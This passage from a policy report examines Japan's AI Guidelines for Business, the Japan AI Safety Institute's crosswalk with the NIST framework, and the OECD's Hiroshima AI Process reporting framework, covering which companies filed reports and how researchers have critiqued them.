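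Article 13 directs the government to prepare guidelines in keeping with the aims of international norms, but it does not name the Hiroshima AI Process or any other source of those norms. The AI Strategic Headquarters adopted the resulting guideline on 19 December 2025. The guideline is meant to encourage voluntary action by everyone involved with AI, and MIC and METI refer readers to it at the start of version 1.2.

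From the Act to the Article 13 guideline to the AI Guidelines for Business, the texts become more detailed and less formal. The Guidelines are still voluntary, but Hirano thought that the Act had made them more important as a standard, and the head of MIC's international bureau agreed. The arrangement may change, since the new AI Basic Plan that the cabinet adopted in July 2026 commits the government to reviewing the system continually, including the Act.

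### The AI Safety Institute and the American framework

Japanese companies that operate abroad also have to deal with other countries' frameworks. The Japan AI Safety Institute, which the government set up on 14 February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, has produced a "crosswalk" between the Guidelines and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A crosswalk matches corresponding parts of two texts so that a company already using one can see how much of the other it covers.

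Such a comparison is useful because the two frameworks define their terms differently. NIST distinguishes between transparency (what happened in a system), explainability (how it reached a decision) and interpretability (why, and what the decision means in context). MIC and METI use "transparency" broadly for disclosing information and reserve "accountability" for taking responsibility. A company that looked only for matching words could miss a duty or do the same work twice.

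The crosswalk is a practical example of the interoperability that the G7 wants, and it required neither country to change its rules. But because it only compares texts, it cannot show that a company has carried out either of them. It also doesn't exempt companies from foreign law, and the ministries advise those that work across borders to follow the law of each country.

The institute has also published guides to AI safety evaluation and red-teaming, and released an evaluation tool. These give developers some of the practical help with testing that the Code lacks.

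### Do companies use the Guidelines?

In February 2025 MIC reported that 79% of the companies that answered its survey knew of the Guidelines, and it credited its publicity work. But companies can know of the Guidelines without applying them, and the surveys have mostly reached companies that were likely to have heard of them. For *「AI事業者ガイドラインの普及・浸透及びAIガバナンスの取組状況等に関する実態把握調査」集計結果* (2024), MIC contacted companies through three industry groups with many AI businesses among their members and aimed for about 50 replies. A year later it used five groups, including the AI Governance Association.

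Jitsuzumi, a member of MIC's panel, warned in March 2026 that the public could misread the latest figures. Because the respondents were the Guidelines' main audience and ideally would all be using the document, Jitsuzumi took the results as a sign that the work was only half done. An MIC official accepted the point and said the next survey might include other industries. The official added that local governments, which the Guidelines also cover, knew less about them than companies did. The surveys therefore give no reliable estimate for Japanese business as a whole.

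### Guidance without penalties

A company can ignore the Guidelines without breaking any law, and the most careless companies are the most likely to do so. MIC and METI still chose soft law because Japan hopes AI will help make up for its shrinking workforce, legislation changes more slowly than the technology, and detailed rules about conduct could discourage innovation. The ministries therefore set goals and let companies decide how to meet them. They also warn that a company may lose business if the public finds its efforts inadequate.

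The argument about speed is only partly convincing. The ministries added AI agents in an ordinary annual revision, which would have been difficult with a statute. But they mentioned "agentic AI", in which several agents work together towards a larger goal, only in a footnote and postponed fuller treatment to a later year. Sudo Osamu, who chairs MIC's main panel, expected agentic AI to require a serious response before the end of 2026. The three reasons also don't deal with companies that do not care, for which the government would need some other form of pressure.

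In May 2025 the government adopted guidelines on how its own offices should buy and use generative AI, and these draw on the AI Guidelines for Business. Suppliers that want government contracts therefore have a commercial reason to know what the business guidelines contain.

The Guidelines could also affect companies through the courts. Kozuka, another member of the panel, argued that a court judging a developer's negligence would ask what steps the developer had taken, and that the Guidelines could represent the steps society considers proper. A developer that had followed them should then not be at fault. Hirano agreed that the Guidelines could come to be used this way, because Japan's Civil Code does not define negligence and judges refer to general social standards. Habuka and Socol de la Osa hope the Hiroshima Code will have the same effect. Such a standard could count against companies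 that disregard the Guidelines as well as protect those that follow them.

So far this is mostly theory. Hirano acknowledged that the field is new and has little case law, and METI was still preparing separate guidance on civil liability for AI in March 2026. The new wording in version 1.2 may also weaken the Code's position in such a case. A claimant could have argued from version 1.1 that the government expected developers of advanced AI to comply with the Code, but version 1.2 supports only the weaker claim that consulting it was advisable.

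## What does the OECD reporting framework ask, and what have companies' reports shown?

The reporting framework is a questionnaire in which organisations publicly describe how they apply the Code of Conduct. The OECD runs it for the G7 and publishes the answers but does not check whether they are true. By the end of November 2026 it had published 25 reports answering the first version of the questionnaire and 35 answering the second. The reports explain how companies organise their work on AI risks, but seldom how well that work succeeds.

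### From the G7's request to the launch

After the ministers promised in March 2024 to monitor the Code, their working group asked the OECD to design a tool for doing so. The OECD drafted one with G7 members and outside experts and tested it between 9 July and 6 September, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Twenty organisations from ten countries took part, including large technology companies, start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI. The countries included Japan but not France or Italy, although Italy held the G7 presidency that year.

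The G7 agreed on the final questionnaire and the rules for using it in December 2024, according to *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* by the MIC officials Teramura and Iida (2025). The OECD opened the framework on 7 February 2025.

### What version 1 asked

Version 1 had 39 questions in seven sections, which together covered the Code's 11 actions. In the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, organisations had to explain:

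1. how they define, find and test for risks;
2. how they reduce those risks and protect data, intellectual property and model weights;
3. what they publish about their systems' abilities, limits and test results;
4. how they fit AI risks into company governance, train staff and deal with incidents;
5. how users can recognise an AI system or AI-generated content;
6. what research on safety and social risks they carry out or fund;
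7. how they use AI for social and environmental goals and help people understand it.

Almost all the questions called for free-text answers. Some were quite specific, such as whether the organisation had a programme to detect insider threats and how often it reviewed its security. Others had companies make the judgements that the Code leaves open. The first question, for example, was how each organisation defined "unreasonable risks".

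The framework is also open to many more organisations than the Code was written for. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed outside study of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) framework, explains that for reporting purposes the OECD counts any machine-based system as advanced if it infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That would include an ordinary spam filter, whereas the G7 had the leading foundation models in mind.

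### Filing a report

An organisation can take part if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI or adheres to the OECD's AI Principles. It completes the form online and confirms that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff then check that the country is eligible, every question is answered and the links work, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD publishes the whole report and lists the organisation under the "HAIP Brand", which is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the Code.

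The only sanction is removal from that listing, which the OECD may impose on an organisation that gave false information, acted contrary to its own report or went more than a year without filing a new one. The OECD doesn't examine the answers, so someone else, such as a journalist or a former employee, would probably have to discover a false one.

The yearly deadline seems to be loosely enforced too. Reports that SoftBank and the Japanese AI developer Preferred Networks filed in April 2025 were still on the OECD's list at the end of November 2026, and neither company had filed a newer one. The OECD was replacing the questionnaire during that time, which may explain why it kept the old reports on the list.

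### Who took part in the first round

Sources give different totals for the first round because organisations could file at any time. The dates on the OECD's list account for the differences.

| Date | Reports published so far | Latest additions |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | 19 | First group, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| 28 May 2025 | 20 | TELUS Digital |
| 18 November 2025 | 24 | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA |
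| 29 December 2025 | 25 | Infosys |

Japan had the most reports, with nine companies among the 25 organisations that MIC counted on 1 May 2026. MIC and METI had given the same figures in March. Seven organisations were American, two were Canadian, two were German, and Denmark, India, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. No organisation from France, Italy or the United Kingdom reported, so the first round covered four of the seven G7 countries.

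Several important developers, including Meta, xAI and France's Mistral AI, did not file reports, and no Chinese company did. The 25 organizations that did file included a preparatory school in South Korea and three firms with fewer than ten employees. The number of filers is therefore a poor measure of how much of the most advanced AI development the framework covers.

### What researchers learned from the reports

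The OECD published its own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* by Perset and Fialho Esposito, in September 2025, when it had 20 reports. The paper groups the answers by theme and describes common practices.

Many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI-based tools, according to EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*.

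In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, the journalist Hersey (2025) noted the wide variation between reports, which came partly from the loose format. Hersey also noted that companies often named EU legislation as an influence on their approach. A practice in a Hiroshima report may therefore result more from EU law than from the G7's voluntary Code.

To learn why companies took part, researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants and held a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, according to the OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework*. Companies' motives varied with the readers they were writing for, who included international bodies and policymakers. The researchers met objections when they suggested ranking or scoring the reports, according to Bogen and colleagues.

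Both projects relied on organisations that had chosen to report. Bogen and colleagues, who work mainly at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology in Washington, drew on a wider range of sources. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed companies, civil society groups and people who had designed the framework. Researchers were the largest group in the survey. About half of all respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

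The study found that preparing a report helped companies clarify who was responsible for what, find gaps, bring scattered policies together and agree on common terms. Companies also hoped to gain the trust of customers and the public. The internal benefits are plausible even if few outsiders read the reports, because staff from different departments have to answer the questions together. But the evidence comes largely from companies that volunteered, and they had reasons to value the exercise.

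The reports were less useful to outsiders. They ran from 9 to 60 pages, and a third relied heavily on links to other documents. Thirteen organisations described practices across the company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Some wrote as developers and others as deployers (organisations that put AI to use). A customer comparing two suppliers might therefore find a company policy in one report and a model's test procedure in the other.

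Bogen and colleagues attribute the reports' lack of detail partly to the questions. Many asked whether an organisation did something but not how, so a company could reply that it had a privacy policy without saying what the policy required. Few reports gave error rates or other test results, and most did not clearly separate existing measures from plans. Some foundation model developers had the staff to write detailed answers but referred readers to documents they had already published.

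### One question, two answers

NEC's and Microsoft's answers to the first question, on how they define and classify risks, illustrate the problem. NEC explains in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it analyses risks according to how data flows through an AI system's life, and adds the results to a company-wide list where necessary. The answer describes a procedure but does not name any risks.

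Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists three capabilities that the company tracks in its most capable models: helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping with serious cyberattacks, and completing expert-level tasks autonomously. Microsoft may release a model rated low or medium risk if suitable safeguards are in place, but models with higher ratings need further review and protection. The company promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk enough.

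Microsoft's answer is more informative because a reader could later ask how the company had rated a particular model. But Microsoft assigns the ratings itself, and its answer contains no results. The contrast with NEC is sharper than usual because Microsoft filed the longest report of the first round. NEC was more specific elsewhere in its report. For example, it scans its internet-facing servers for vulnerabilities every quarter and admits that it pays no rewards to people who report flaws.

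Companies may also mean different things by "independent testing". NEC says that security specialists from NEC or its group can carry out such tests if they do not belong to the project, although it also uses outside assessors for generative AI. Another company might count only outside assessors as independent. Neither the Code nor the questionnaire specifies who counts as independent, so a count of companies reporting such tests could combine different practices.

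### Version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new version keeps the seven sections but combines tick-boxes with written answers. Model developers, application developers and deployers now answer questions suited to their roles, and the form is simpler for small firms, according to the OECD (2026). The form also includes questions about AI agents.

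More than 50 organisations pledged to use the new version (57, according to MIC). The OECD published 31 reports on 2 October and four more in November. Based on the OECD's lists, only about 20 of the organisations that pledged had filed by the end of November. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among those that had not. Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT filed although they were not on the list of pledges.

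The missing organisations have until 15 January 2027 to submit reports, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. The OECD originally wanted reports by 1 September for its next full analysis.

France, which held the G7 presidency, went from no reports in the first round to ten in the second, the most of any country. Japan had eight, six of them from companies that had reported before. Preferred Networks, SoftBank and ABEJA did not report again. Version 2.0 has brought in more companies that build applications or use AI, but Meta and xAI, the most obvious absences among developers of advanced models, still did not report.

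In early results published in the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the first 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, and 20 of those report specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to. A model that is harmless on its own can become dangerous once it has access to a company's payment system. The figures are based on the companies' own accounts, but such a count would have been hard to produce from the essays of the first round.

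### Does version 2.0 answer the criticism?

Version 2.0 deals fairly well with the confusion over roles and the difficulty of comparing answers. It may also reduce the work for companies that follow EU rules. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, the safety group CeSIA found that 80% of the questions concern requirements that those rules also cover. The match is strong or partial for 58% of these questions, or slightly less than half of the whole questionnaire. A company could reuse some of its evidence but would still have to complete the rest of the report.

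Verification remains a problem in the new version. The OECD still publishes whatever an organisation submits without reviewing it, and tick-box answers are no easier to verify than written ones.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, welcome the structured questions and the attention to agents and systemic risks, but identify a further gap. Some answer options mention particular risk areas, and organisations can use one question to describe when their systems could pose an intolerable risk. But the form has no question about which risks an organisation faces or which safeguard deals with which risk. A company could therefore describe its whole process for managing risks without naming any of them.

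Suppose a bank reports that a committee reviews every chatbot before release and that staff monitor it afterwards. Readers would learn that the bank has controls, but not whether it is worried about fraud, leaked account details or bad financial advice. They also couldn't judge whether staff monitoring is a sensible response to any of these risks.

Saeri and colleagues found this pattern more generally when they examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the top 100, 71 described safeguards but rarely tied them to a specific risk. Most of the documents were collected before version 2.0 existed, and the sample leaves out unlisted developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Saeri and colleagues therefore criticize what the version 2.0 form allows, but do not show how many companies have used the loophole. Some companies will name their risks anyway, as Microsoft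 did in 2025.

Saeri and colleagues want every large company to report on a short list of common risks, with others added according to its industry and its role in AI. This would be a modest change to the questionnaire and would make the answers much more useful. They say a company can acknowledge a risk without describing its defences in detail, in response to the possible objection that naming risks would help attackers.

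They also point to climate reporting, which began as voluntary and inconsistent. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to publish their emissions, those companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. This gives some reason to hope that disclosure can change conduct, but the UK companies were legally required to report, and the Hiroshima framework imposes no such duty.

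### Japanese help with reporting

MIC has done most of the Japanese government's published work on the framework. In June 2026 it issued a guide that explains the purpose of each question and what a good answer might contain. MIC based the guide on first-round reports and warns that some questions have changed in version 2.0. Companies can use the guide to see what others have disclosed, but they need to check the current form.

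MIC also worked with the OECD, Microsoft and the Indian company Infosys to host a discussion of the framework in New Delhi in February 2026, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*. Iida, an adviser to the ministry, was chairing both the Friends Group and the OECD's Digital Policy Committee by July 2025.

The University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026) offers more practical help, including a worksheet that staff can pass between departments to collect the information for a report. Jitsuzumi, one of its three authors, also sits on MIC's expert panel.

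The Japan AI Safety Institute hosts Teramura and Iida's slides on its website, and MIC's guide refers companies to the institute's publications on safety evaluation and red-teaming. The institute, MIC and the Cabinet Office also supported an event on the framework in November 2025. The University of Tokyo (2026) does not list METI among the event's supporters.

METI's documented part is mostly indirect. It joined in the G7 ministers' decision to monitor the Code, and it uses the AI Guidelines for Business to encourage developers to take part. According to MIC, a Canadian toolkit for small companies also recommends those Guidelines for technical advice. METI may have used its industry contacts to encourage companies to report, but the published guidance on reporting comes from MIC and the universities.
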